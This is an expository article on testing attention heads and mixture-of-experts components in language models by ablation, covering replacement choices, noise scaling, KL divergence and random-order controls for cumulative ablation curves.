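# Testing which attention heads and experts matter in a language model by ablation, and what KL divergence can and cannot show

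## Attention heads, experts and what removing them can show

Ablation tests whether a part of a neural network matters. An experimenter removes the part's contribution, runs the network again on the same inputs and measures what changes. In large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the part is often an attention head, a small unit that moves information from one place in a text to another. It can also be an expert, one of several blocks of which the model uses only a few for each word. Researchers use the results to explain how models produce their outputs, to make models smaller and sometimes to change what models do. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews work that suppressed toxic output by acting on selected heads.

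The removal itself is easy. Interpreting it takes some knowledge of how a model adds up the output of its parts.

### From tokens to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means that token is more likely to come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the next-token probabilities are roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

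In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each token begins as a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts, an attention module and a feed-forward block, and each part computes an update and adds it to the vector. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll these additions into a single sum, which for a model with $L$ layers reads

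$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\text{Attn}_\ell + \text{FFN}_\ell\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $\text{Attn}_\ell$ is the attention update of layer $\ell$, and $\text{FFN}_\ell$ is its feed-forward update. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts $h_L$ into logits.

Removing one term from the sum also changes the later terms, because each layer computes its updates from the total so far. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, split a model's logits into a direct contribution from each head and each feed-forward block. They note that this split leaves out a component's indirect effect, which comes from changing the input of later layers. An ablation that lets the rest of the network run on the changed input measures both effects together.

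The formula also omits layer normalisation, a step that rescales the stream before each part uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that for a fixed input this amounts to little more than multiplying by a constant. But the constant depends on the vector, so deleting one term also changes the weight of the others.

### Heads and experts as sums

An attention module contains several heads that work in parallel. At token position $i$, head $h$ assigns a weight $A_{ij}^h$ to each position $j$ that it can draw on, and the weights add up to one. It then takes the weighted average of what those positions have to offer. Software usually stacks the results of all heads end to end and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, the output projection $W_O$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that this is the same as cutting $W_O$ into one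 slice per head and adding up the products:

$$\text{Attn}(x)_i=\sum_{h} W_O^{h}\, r_i^{h},\qquad r_i^{h}=\sum_{j} A_{ij}^{h}\, W_V^{h}\, x_j$$

In this formula, $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and the matrix $W_V^h$ extracts the part of it that head $h$ passes on. Ablating a head by deletion means dropping its term. The experimenter has to zero $r^h$ before the projection, because the projection spreads every head across the output entries. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that instead zeroed a slice of the finished sum, which removed a little of every head.

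Some models replace the feed-forward block with a mixture of experts: $N$ feed-forward networks side by side, of which only $k$ process a given token. A router, typically a single matrix $W_r$ with a bias $b$, gives each expert a score, and the $k$ experts with the highest scores run. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, write the layer's output as a weighted sum over the selected set $S$:

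$$y=\sum_{i\in S} g_i\,E_i(x),\qquad g_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{s_j}},\qquad s=W_r x+b$$

The layer adds $y$ to the residual stream like any other update. The four models that Yoon and colleagues studied give an idea of the proportions:

| Model | Layers | Experts per layer | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 32 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 64, plus 2 shared | 6, plus the 2 shared |
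| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 |

Shared experts process every token, whatever the router's scores.

Designs differ in how they compute the weights $g_i$. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) describes how GPT-OSS-20B applies the softmax to the selected experts only, so their weights add up to one. *RouterInterp* (2026) gives a version that applies the softmax to all the experts before selection. If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 and the router selects the top two, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 under the first rule and 0.61 and 0.22 under the second, which assigns the other 0.17 to experts that don't run. When an expert is deleted before the router computes its weights, the rule determines how much weight the remaining experts take on.

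How often the router selects an expert is weak evidence of how much the model needs it, which is a reason to test experts by removing them. Using correct solutions to hard mathematics problems, Yoon and colleagues replaced the router's choice of experts in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B with 32 alternative sets of the same size, and compared the probability of the actual next token under each set. On most tokens the choice hardly mattered. On the 6.9% of tokens where that probability averaged one half or less across the alternatives, the router's choice was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time, compared with about 3% for a random pick.

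### What a removal can show

If deleting one head lowers a model's score on a copying task, the drop supports only the claim that the head affects the output. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the head affects copying more than it affects other tasks, or the still stronger claim that it carries out a particular computation, such as finding the earlier occurrence of a word and passing on what followed it. Removing the head could have disrupted the whole network, which would lower the copying score along with every other score.

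Huang ranks such claims from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability (an observer can read the information off the component's activity), intervention effect, specific causal contribution, and mechanistic role. Ablation evidence starts at "intervention effect", and Huang's experiment shows how hard it can be to establish the stronger claims. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads, Huang used half of a set of copying examples to find the five heads whose individual removal did the most harm, and the other half to check them. The five heads do affect copying. On the fresh examples, removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for heads drawn at random. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms; a loss of 0.412 nats multiplies a probability by about 0.66.)

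Huang then subtracted the damage that the same removals did to an arithmetic task. The difference was 0.139 nats, and about 8% of random sets of heads produced one at least as large. In a larger rerun, the difference fell to 0.056 nats, which about 27% of random sets matched. DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, did pass this test, so the question remains open. Arithmetic is also an odd choice for comparison, because GPT-2 small got none of the sums right. For GPT-2, Huang claims only an intervention effect.

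Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) are less strict. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, they use a hierarchy of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which distinguishes whether two things go together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether changing one would have altered the outcome in a particular case. They annotated 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models and found that roughly half can be read as claiming more than the method supports. Much of this depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors may use out of habit. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to the field's terminology still being young rather than to unreliable findings.

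*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires more evidence than any single removal can provide to support the claim that components carry out a computation. Removing the components should destroy the behaviour, and restoring them should bring it back. A simpler replacement should preserve the behaviour, and the effect should also hold on examples that were not used to find the components.

### Necessity and sufficiency

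Removing a component tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour fails without it. Restoring the component's normal activity while the others are still disrupted tests whether that activity is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the difference between necessary and sufficient components with a toy circuit in which components A and B feed a component C, and only C connects to the output. If C switches on when A or B is on, removing just one of them changes nothing because the other still switches C on, so each is sufficient but not necessary. If C requires both, removing either one switches C off, so each is necessary but not sufficient.

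Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour. To test whether it is sufficient, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on an altered prompt where the behaviour fails, copy in the component's activity from a run where it succeeds, and check whether the behaviour returns. In the either-or circuit, patching A restores the output, but ablating A has no effect because the other component still produces it. So if removing a component has no effect, the component may be idle, or other components may do the same job. They may have done it all along, or they may have shifted to compensate after the removal.

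A removal that has a clear effect also needs careful interpretation. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a claim about a particular prompt. An average over many prompts cannot establish this, because the removal might ruin half the cases and leave the rest unchanged. Experimenters can largely address this problem by running the same prompt with and without the head. The harder part of the objection is deciding what to hold fixed in the second run, since every later layer can respond to the removal.

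### How head removal entered the field

Early studies of transformers mostly looked at attention weights and took a high weight as a sign of importance. According to Kadem and Zheng, two studies undermined that assumption in 2019. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could produce identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing the tokens with the highest weights often made little difference. Intervening on the model might therefore show what matters where inspecting attention weights could not.

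Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each head's term in the attention sum by a mask variable $\xi_h$, equal to 1 or 0, and switched heads off one at a time. They tested an English-to-French translation model with 16 heads in each attention module, and BERT, a language model with 144 heads that they had tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most heads were dispensable individually. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the part of the translation model that processes the source sentence, only 8 changed the translation score significantly when removed, and 4 of those removals improved it. (With 96 tests at the 1% level, chance alone would yield about one such result.) Many attention modules also worked with only their best head. But in the last module that links the translation to the source sentence, keeping only one head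 reduced a translation score of 36 by more than 13 points.

Removing many heads at once gave a less comfortable picture. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by how strongly the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the model's prediction error, responds to each mask,

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

and removed them in steps of a tenth, lowest scores first. The translation model could lose up to 20% of its heads and BERT up to 40% without noticeable harm. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply. Heads that looked dispensable one by one were not dispensable as a group, as the either-or circuit would lead one to expect. Tellingly, ranking the heads by the damage each did when removed alone worked less well than ranking them by $I_h$. The wording in the 2019 paper is careful on this point: a head without effect is redundant *given the rest of the model*.

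Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, removed heads to explain a behaviour rather than to shrink a model. They loosely compared this to a genetic knockout, in which biologists disable a gene to learn its function. They suspected that models learn from context using induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss at the 500th token of a text and its loss at the 50th. They removed heads more than 50,000 times, and in small models without feed-forward blocks, almost all of this learning appeared to come from induction heads.

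They drew weaker conclusions about small models with feed-forward blocks. In those models, removing a head might disrupt a block that expects its output, even if the head played no meaningful part itself. A block might also use two heads but still work with one. They had no ablations to report for their full-scale models. For most of their published results, they recorded all attention weights in an intact run and forced later heads to reuse them, so a removal could change what those heads passed on but not which positions they drew from. A full removal that lets the attention weights change might have given different numbers.

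### What an experimenter has to settle

These cases leave anyone planning an ablation with a list of decisions.

1. What takes the place of the component's output: zero, an average, the output from another prompt, or the original with noise added?
2. If several components go, in what order, and how much damage does removing the same number at random do?
3. Do other components cover for the missing one, so that the effect understates its role?
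4. If the component is an expert, what does the router do with the tokens that the expert would have processed?
5. How far do the next-token probabilities move? KL divergence condenses the change into one number.
6. Does the model still get its answers right? Benchmark accuracy counts them.
7. What if probabilities and answers disagree? *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists, among the assumptions behind activation patching, that the metric reflects the causal property of interest. Ablation rests on the same assumption.
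8. Which claim do all these choices, taken together in one study, support: an effect on the output, a special role in one task, or a particular computation?

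## Deleting a component, replacing its output or adding noise

To test a head, an experimenter has to decide where in the computation to intervene and what to replace the head's output with. The choice of where to intervene can change which heads appear important.

### Removing a head before the projection mixes it

Suppose an attention module has two heads whose outputs at some position are single numbers, 2 and 3. The output projection multiplies the first by the row (1, 1) and the second by the row (1, −1), then adds the results:

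$$2\cdot(1,1)+3\cdot(1,-1)=(5,-1)$$

Removing head one drops the first term and leaves (3, −3). If a programmer instead sets the first entry of the finished output to zero, assuming that entry belongs to head one, the result is (0, −1). This removes head one's 2 and head two's 3 from the first entry, but leaves head one's 2 in the second entry.

To measure how this mistake affects results, Huang ablated each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small with both the faulty method and the correct one, and computed how far each ablation lowered the log-probability of the right word in the copying task. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. In DistilGPT2 the correlation was 0.001.

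The error is easy to miss because the faulty program runs normally and produces a ranking of heads that looks like any other. To guard against it, Huang's code includes short tests that the requested slice of the projection's input is zero, that every other entry is unchanged, and that the output returns exactly to normal afterwards. Huang audited only one existing program, so it's unclear how many published results have this problem. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) describes the correct procedure, zeroing each head's slice of the projection's input at every token position.

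### Heads that share keys and values

In the original transformer design, each head has its own queries, keys and values. A head compares the query at the current position with the key at each position it can draw on, and the comparison sets the attention weights. The values are what it then averages and passes on. Many newer models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values. With $h$ query heads and $n_{\text{kv}}$ shared sets, head $i$ computes

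$$\text{Attn}_i=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i\,K_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor},\qquad r=\frac{h}{n_{\text{kv}}}$$

where $d$ is the length of a query vector and the brackets round down. A layer of the model Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and 4 shared sets, so each set serves seven heads. Zeroing one slice before the output projection removes one query head. Zeroing one set of shared values removes seven.

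This matters when researchers count heads. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Qwen2.5 models with three Pythia models, which don't share keys and values. One task, indirect object identification, used sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went home, Tom gave a key to", which should continue with "Anna". Venkatesh removed heads until the model had lost 80% of its preference for the right name. This took one removal in each Qwen model and two to five in the Pythia models. On repeated random sequences, it took two to six removals in the Qwen models, and 22 and 28 in the two larger Pythia models.

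The removals in the two model families differ in size, which weakens Venkatesh's conclusion that grouped-query attention concentrates a task in fewer heads and would therefore make large models easier to study. In each Qwen model, the five heads with the largest effects on the name task all belong to a single group. Venkatesh attributes this to the fact that ablating one shared key-value set removes a whole group of query heads. Qwen2.5-1.5B has six query heads per set, so its six removals on the repeated sequences could remove as many as 36 query heads. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the families differ in training data and training recipe. A fairer count would zero single slices before the projection in both families and report the removal of shared sets separately.

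### What to put in the gap

After choosing where to intervene, the experimenter has to replace the head's output with something, even if it is only a row of zeros. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the options in a common notation. Let $A(x)$ be the component's normal output on input $x$, and let $M(x,a)$ be the model's output when the experimenter sets the component's output to $a$ and runs the rest of the model.

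| Method | Ablated model |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $M(x,\,0)$ |
| Mean ablation | $M(x,\,\mathbb{E}[A(X')])$ |
| Resample ablation | $M(x,\,A(X'))$, with $X'$ another input drawn at random |
| Optimal ablation | $M(x,\,a^*)$, with $a^*$ the constant that does least damage |

To see how these methods differ, suppose a head outputs a single number, 8 on half of all prompts and 12 on the other half. Its output is a constant 10 plus a part that varies with the prompt, either −2 or +2.

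Zero ablation removes both the constant part of a head's output and the part that varies with the prompt. *Thinking Sparks!*, a 2025 paper on attention heads in reasoning models, separates these parts explicitly and notes that mean ablation removes only the variation. In the example, zeroing changes the head's output by 8 or 12, although only the deviation of 2 carries information about the prompt. The later layers were trained with values near 10 from this head, and they now receive a value it never produces. If the model's score drops, the missing constant may be the cause. Huang points out the same weakness in the GPT-2 experiments, which used only zero ablation.

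Zeroing can still be justified. *Thinking Sparks!* uses it to test whether a model still performs well on benchmarks with certain heads removed entirely, and benchmark questions vary too much for there to be an obvious average to replace the heads' outputs with. The paper therefore treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads "under complete removal".

Mean ablation would replace the head's output with 10. The later layers would still get the constant they normally receive, but the head itself never produces 10, which lies between its two real values. The result also depends on which inputs are averaged. The 2026 paper *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* uses two averages. For tests in which the prompt contains a few solved examples, it averages each head's activity at the last token over 29 such tasks. For the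 prediction of ordinary text, it uses the head's average on ordinary text. An average over a narrow set of prompts preserves whatever those prompts have in common. If every reference prompt requires a translation into French, the average output of a head that signals "French" will still carry that signal, so the head will look unimportant when it is ablated.

Resample ablation uses the head's real output on another prompt. In the example, it inserts the correct value half the time, by luck, and a value that is off by 4 the other half. The root-mean-square change is $\sqrt{8}\approx 2.8$, against 2 for mean ablation. The factor of $\sqrt{2}$ holds generally, because two independent draws differ by twice the variance:

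$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert A(X)-A(X')\rVert^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert A(X)-\mathbb{E}[A]\rVert^2$$

Later layers now receive natural values, but these may contradict the rest of the residual stream. A head that normally signals that Tom occurs twice might instead signal that another name does. Li and Janson call this *spoofing* and contrast it with *deletion*, the loss of the head's contribution. They argue that a measure of importance should capture deletion and as little spoofing as possible.

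One way to limit spoofing is to take the replacement from a matched prompt, for instance the same sentence with different names. This is counterfactual ablation. It needs prompts that can be paired in this way, and it leaves in place anything that the two prompts share. Li and Janson's own method is to search for the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(X,a),\,M(X)\big)$$

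Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance from the original model's output. There is no formula for $a^*$, so the search for it starts from the mean and uses gradient descent. The search would stay at the mean if everything after the head were linear and $\mathcal{L}$ were a squared error, but in a real network it can move some distance away.

No replacement that ignores the prompt does less damage on average than the exact optimal constant. Resampling, for example, amounts to picking a constant at random for each prompt, and the average damage over many constants can't be lower than the damage from the best one. All these methods delete the same information about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond the optimum to spoofing, in which the replacement misleads the later layers. For the median component on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the optimal constant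 caused 11.1% of the damage caused by zeroing, 33.0% of that caused by mean ablation and 17.7% of that caused by resampling. If their argument is right, spoofing caused most of the damage that the usual methods measured on this task.

I think the numbers are less decisive than that for one reason that has nothing to do with the arithmetic.

The search fits the constant to the task, so the constant can do part of what the head does. If most prompts in a set need the same increase in the scores of names, a constant can provide it, and the head that normally does so will look dispensable. Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of the ablation. Someone who plans to delete the head permanently can keep the constant with almost no extra computation, by adding it to the layer as a fixed term.

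The choice of replacement also affects which heads stand out. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well removing one head at a time identifies backup heads in GPT-2 small, heads that take over when another fails. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the resulting ranking scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with random vectors of matching mean and spread, and 0.753 with means. Sometimes the choice makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar losses from zero and mean ablation of five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Running an experiment with two replacement values takes little extra work and can show whether the choice matters.

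### Letting later attention change, or freezing it

A removed head can affect a later head in two ways. It can change the values that the later head passes on, and it can change the queries and keys that determine where the later head draws them from. In what Olsson and colleagues call a full ablation, both can change. In their pattern-preserving ablation, later heads reuse the attention weights from an intact run, so that only the values change. If $x$ is the residual stream in the intact run and $\tilde{x}$ the stream after the removal, a later head computes

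$$\text{full: }\ \sum_j A_{ij}(\tilde{x})\,W_V\,\tilde{x}_j\qquad\qquad \text{pattern-preserving: }\ \sum_j A_{ij}(x)\,W_V\,\tilde{x}_j$$

Suppose the later head draws on two positions with values 10 and 0, and normally gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so its output is 9. Suppose also that the earlier head contributes only the signal that favours the first position. After a full ablation of the earlier head, the weights become 0.5 and 0.5, and the output falls to 5. After a pattern-preserving ablation, the weights stay the same, so the output is still 9 and the earlier head appears to do nothing.

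Induction heads are a real example of this. An induction head relies on an earlier head that marks each token with the one before it, and uses that mark to find the position to draw on. Freezing the attention weights hides that kind of contribution, but it isolates what a head contributes to the content that later heads move around. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, kept the other heads' original attention when they tested whether particular heads worsen the fit between a model's predictions and human reading times. The results were mixed across models and texts.

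Both versions give later layers unnatural input. In a full ablation, these layers compute their attention from a stream with a piece missing. In a pattern-preserving ablation, they combine attention weights from one run with values from another, which the model would never do by itself.

Some studies use the word "ablation" for an intervention on a head's attention. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) sets a head's attention scores, the numbers that the softmax turns into weights, to minus infinity for "zero ablation" and to their mean for "mean ablation". Equal scores give equal weights, so under mean ablation the head outputs a plain average over every position it can attend to, and that average still varies with the prompt. This kind of mean ablation therefore removes the head's selectivity but leaves some of its information, whereas replacing the head's output with a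 mean removes all the information that varies.

### Adding noise to inputs and activations

An experimenter can also leave a component in place and disturb it with random values, usually Gaussian noise, whose values follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A(x)+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Li and Janson classify adding noise to a component's output as a partial ablation, since the original value is still part of the sum. Later layers can recover most of that value if the noise is weak, but strong noise gives them vectors unlike any that occurred in training. Adjusting the noise strength makes it easy to compare small and large disturbances of the same component.

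Noise on the input has the longest history in this field, where researchers used it to corrupt prompts for activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise to the embeddings of key tokens with swapping a key token for a similar one. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings.

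*Name mover* heads in GPT-2 small copy a name to the end of the sentence in indirect object identification. On intact prompts like the one about Anna and Tom, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Swapping the second "Tom" for "Anna" makes Tom the correct answer, and the heads' attention followed the same pattern with the names exchanged. With noise on the second "Tom", the heads put 0.26 of their attention on one name and 0.21 on the other.

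Zhang and Nanda then restored the normal activity of the heads that steer the name movers. This brought back all of the model's preference for the right name after a token swap, but only about half of it after noise. The noise had evidently disturbed more than the information the experiment was meant to remove. It also made a helpful head in the first layer look harmful. Zhang and Nanda called this evidence tentative and didn't claim that results obtained with noise were illusory. They advised swapping tokens where possible and using noise only for prompts with no suitable substitute.

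More recently, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, gave eight models two sentences, disturbed the attention and feed-forward outputs of every layer for one of them, and asked which sentence it was. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%.

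To check whether noise was simply pulling the answer towards the disturbed sentence, Fornasiere and colleagues asked easy questions about the content, such as which sentence was about animals. The models still answered at least 95% of them correctly over a range of noise strengths. The researchers also showed the models a single sentence and asked whether it had been disturbed. Without any disturbance, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest noise used for each model, most models said yes at least 95.9% of the time, though Olmo3.1-32B rarely did.

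In an ablation, noise can therefore add a signal as well as destroy one, so some of the change in a model's output may be a response to the disturbance itself. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed all the layers, or a third of them, so their results don't show whether noise in a single head has this effect.

### Why equal noise is not equal damage

The same experiments show that a value of $\sigma$ means little by itself. For each model, the table lists the strongest noise at which the model could not pick out the disturbed sentence, and the strongest at which it still answered at least 95% of the easy questions correctly.

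| Model | Strongest unnoticed $\sigma$ | Strongest tolerated $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.009 | 0.04 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.14 | 0.27 |

Noise of 0.05 is more than ten times what Mistral-Small-24B tolerates, but it has no visible effect on Seed-OSS-36B. This is probably because activations differ in size between models, so the same noise is large relative to one vector and tiny relative to another. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) avoids this problem by scaling the noise to a fixed fraction of the vector's length. In its tests, accuracy stayed within 2–5% of normal when the noise was a fifth of the vector's length. At higher noise levels, accuracy fell steeply, then levelled off near chance.

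Noise on weights raises the same issue, and components also differ in their number of weights. If each of a component's $n$ weights receives independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared length of the noise is $n\sigma^2$. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to a head's query rows and output-projection columns. In a model whose residual stream has 2,048 entries and whose heads have 128, these rows and columns hold about 524,000 weights per head. An expert with three matrices of 2,048 by 768 holds about 4.7 million, nine times as many, so at equal $\sigma$ the noise on the expert is about three times as long.

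A simple correction is to scale the noise to each matrix $W$:

$$\sigma_W=\alpha\,\frac{\lVert W\rVert_F}{\sqrt{n}},\qquad \lVert W\rVert_F=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

Scaling the noise to a fraction $\alpha$ of the root-mean-square size of a matrix's weights makes the noise's norm about $\alpha$ times the matrix's norm, whatever the matrix's size. If typical weights are 0.02 in one matrix and 0.10 in another, $\alpha=0.1$ gives noise of 0.002 and 0.010. Using 0.010 for both would disturb the first matrix by half its typical weight and the second by a tenth. For a head, the root-mean-square should include only the rows or columns that belong to it. Because weight noise usually stays fixed across prompts, an experiment needs several independent draws to show that its result doesn't depend on one particular draw.

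### Why KL divergence grows with the square of the noise

Differences in noise strength become larger still when the experimenter measures the outcome with KL divergence. KL divergence is zero when the next-token probabilities haven't changed, and positive otherwise. No change is therefore the bottom of a curve, and near the bottom a smooth curve is flat, so the first thing to grow is the square of the disturbance. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, gives the formula for a small change $\delta$ in the weights:

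$$\text{KL}\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta$$

The matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, records how strongly the output probabilities react to a change in each direction.

For example, if two tokens are equally likely, raising the logit of one by 0.2 gives a KL divergence of about 0.005 nats. Raising it by 0.4 gives about 0.020, four times as much for twice the change. In the earlier comparison, adding noise three times as long to the expert's output would make the expert look nine times as important as the head, even if the model were equally sensitive to both.

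Felicio tested the formula by adding Gaussian noise to the weights of language models. Measured KL divergence was within 11% of the prediction between 0.001 and 0.05 nats, with a median ratio of 0.986, and within 15% up to 0.25 nats. Beyond 2 nats, the median measured value was 1.4 times the predicted one. So an experimenter can't reliably extrapolate from the effect of weak noise on a head to the effect of deleting it.

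*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) uses the same expansion for noise on activations. The expected KL divergence is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tr}(F\Sigma)$, where $\Sigma$ describes how strong the noise is in each direction. The effect therefore depends on the noise's direction as well as its length. If $F$ is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, noise of length 0.1 produces a KL divergence of about 0.05 nats in the first and 0.0005 in the second. Scaling noise to each matrix makes the disturbances comparable in size, but the model can still be more sensitive to some of them than to others.

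The same reasoning applies to replacement, since replacing an output with its mean also pushes the residual stream some distance in some direction. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested how much of the damage comes from the push alone. In image classifiers, they replaced the output of whole blocks with its mean. For comparison, they shuffled the entries of the resulting change and added the shuffled version at the same place. The shuffled change has the same length as the original but no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

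In the smallest MambaVision model, which combines attention with another type of block called Mamba, the real and shuffled ablations did almost the same damage. Averaged over blocks, the difference in accuracy lay between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. Per unit of disturbance, the positions of the attention blocks were several times more sensitive than those of the Mamba blocks. The match was close partly because removing a single block lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points on average. In DeiT-Small, a classifier built only on attention, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one, so the content of the blocks clearly mattered there. Kousar and Zia made the shuffled comparison only in image classifiers, but an experimenter could do the same for an attention head in a language model.

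## Removing components in ranked order and comparing with random removal

Removing any one head usually does a model little harm, so researchers often remove heads in growing groups. They rank all the heads by some score, remove them from the top down and plot how fast performance falls, which gives a cumulative ablation curve. A steep fall alone doesn't show that the score finds important heads, because removing heads at random also makes a model worse.

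### The procedure

1. Split the data in two. Use the first part to give every component a score.
2. Sort the components by score, and fix the order before touching the second part.
3. On the second part, measure the intact model. Then remove the top component, the top two, the top three and so on, never putting any back.
4. Plot the measure against the fraction of components removed.
5. Do the same with random orders, and compare the curves.

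Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and 50% after the top-ranked tenth of its heads is removed. If removing a random tenth lowers accuracy to 74%, then 6 points of the 30-point drop come from removing that many heads, and the other 24 come from removing the ones ranked highest.

The steps can grow as more heads are removed. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, by Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, removes 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 20 and 32 heads, and so on until none are left. At that point all the heads are gone whatever the order, so the curves must meet, and if they don't, the code has a bug.

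A head's score can be any number assigned to it, such as the damage from removing that head alone, a gradient, a feature of its attention, or a statistic of how heads vary together. The synergy ranking of Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues uses the last of these.

### Why the scores need their own data

Measuring the damage on the same data that produced the ranking makes the top heads look more important than they are. If 144 heads all had no effect and were scored with random measurement error of 0.05 nats, the five highest scores would still average about 0.11 nats, because choosing the highest scores selects heads with large positive errors. On fresh data, those five heads would average about zero.

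This matters more when the scores are noisy. Huang scored the 144 heads of GPT-2 small separately on two halves of the copying examples, and the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.974, so noise had little influence there. The correlation could be much lower in a study with a few dozen hard questions and a yes-or-no measure.

The choice of how many heads to remove can also overfit the data. To avoid this, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three data splits in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, which looked for heads that influence whether a model reports a change made to its internal activity. They selected heads on training data and used validation data to settle on 32 heads. On the validation data, the selected heads also had larger effects than random sets of heads from the same layers. They then measured the effect on test data, which shared no concepts or candidate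 tokens with the other splits.

### What each comparison rules out

| Comparison | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Uniform random | Any removal of this size does as much damage |
| Layer-matched random | The damage depends only on which layers lose heads |
| Reverse order | Heads at both ends of the ranking matter more than average |
| Rival ranking | Any sensible score would do as well |

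Uniform random removal is the easiest control to run, but it can mislead badly when a few components are critical. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) skipped whole layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Six of its 24 layers use ordinary attention, and the other 18 use linear attention, which needs less compute. Skipping the six ordinary attention layers raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per token) from 7.6 to 625. Skipping six random layers raised it to an average of 41,154 across five random sets, which makes the ordinary attention layers look 66 times less harmful to remove than random ones.

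Almost all of that average came from one set, which contained the model's first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four sets averaged 350, and removing the attention layers did more harm than removing those sets. The first layer uses linear attention, so the targeted set could never have contained it, while a random set of six layers has a one-in-four chance of doing so. Borobia and colleagues advise caution about this control because of its high variance, but reporting the median or all five values would have made the problem obvious.

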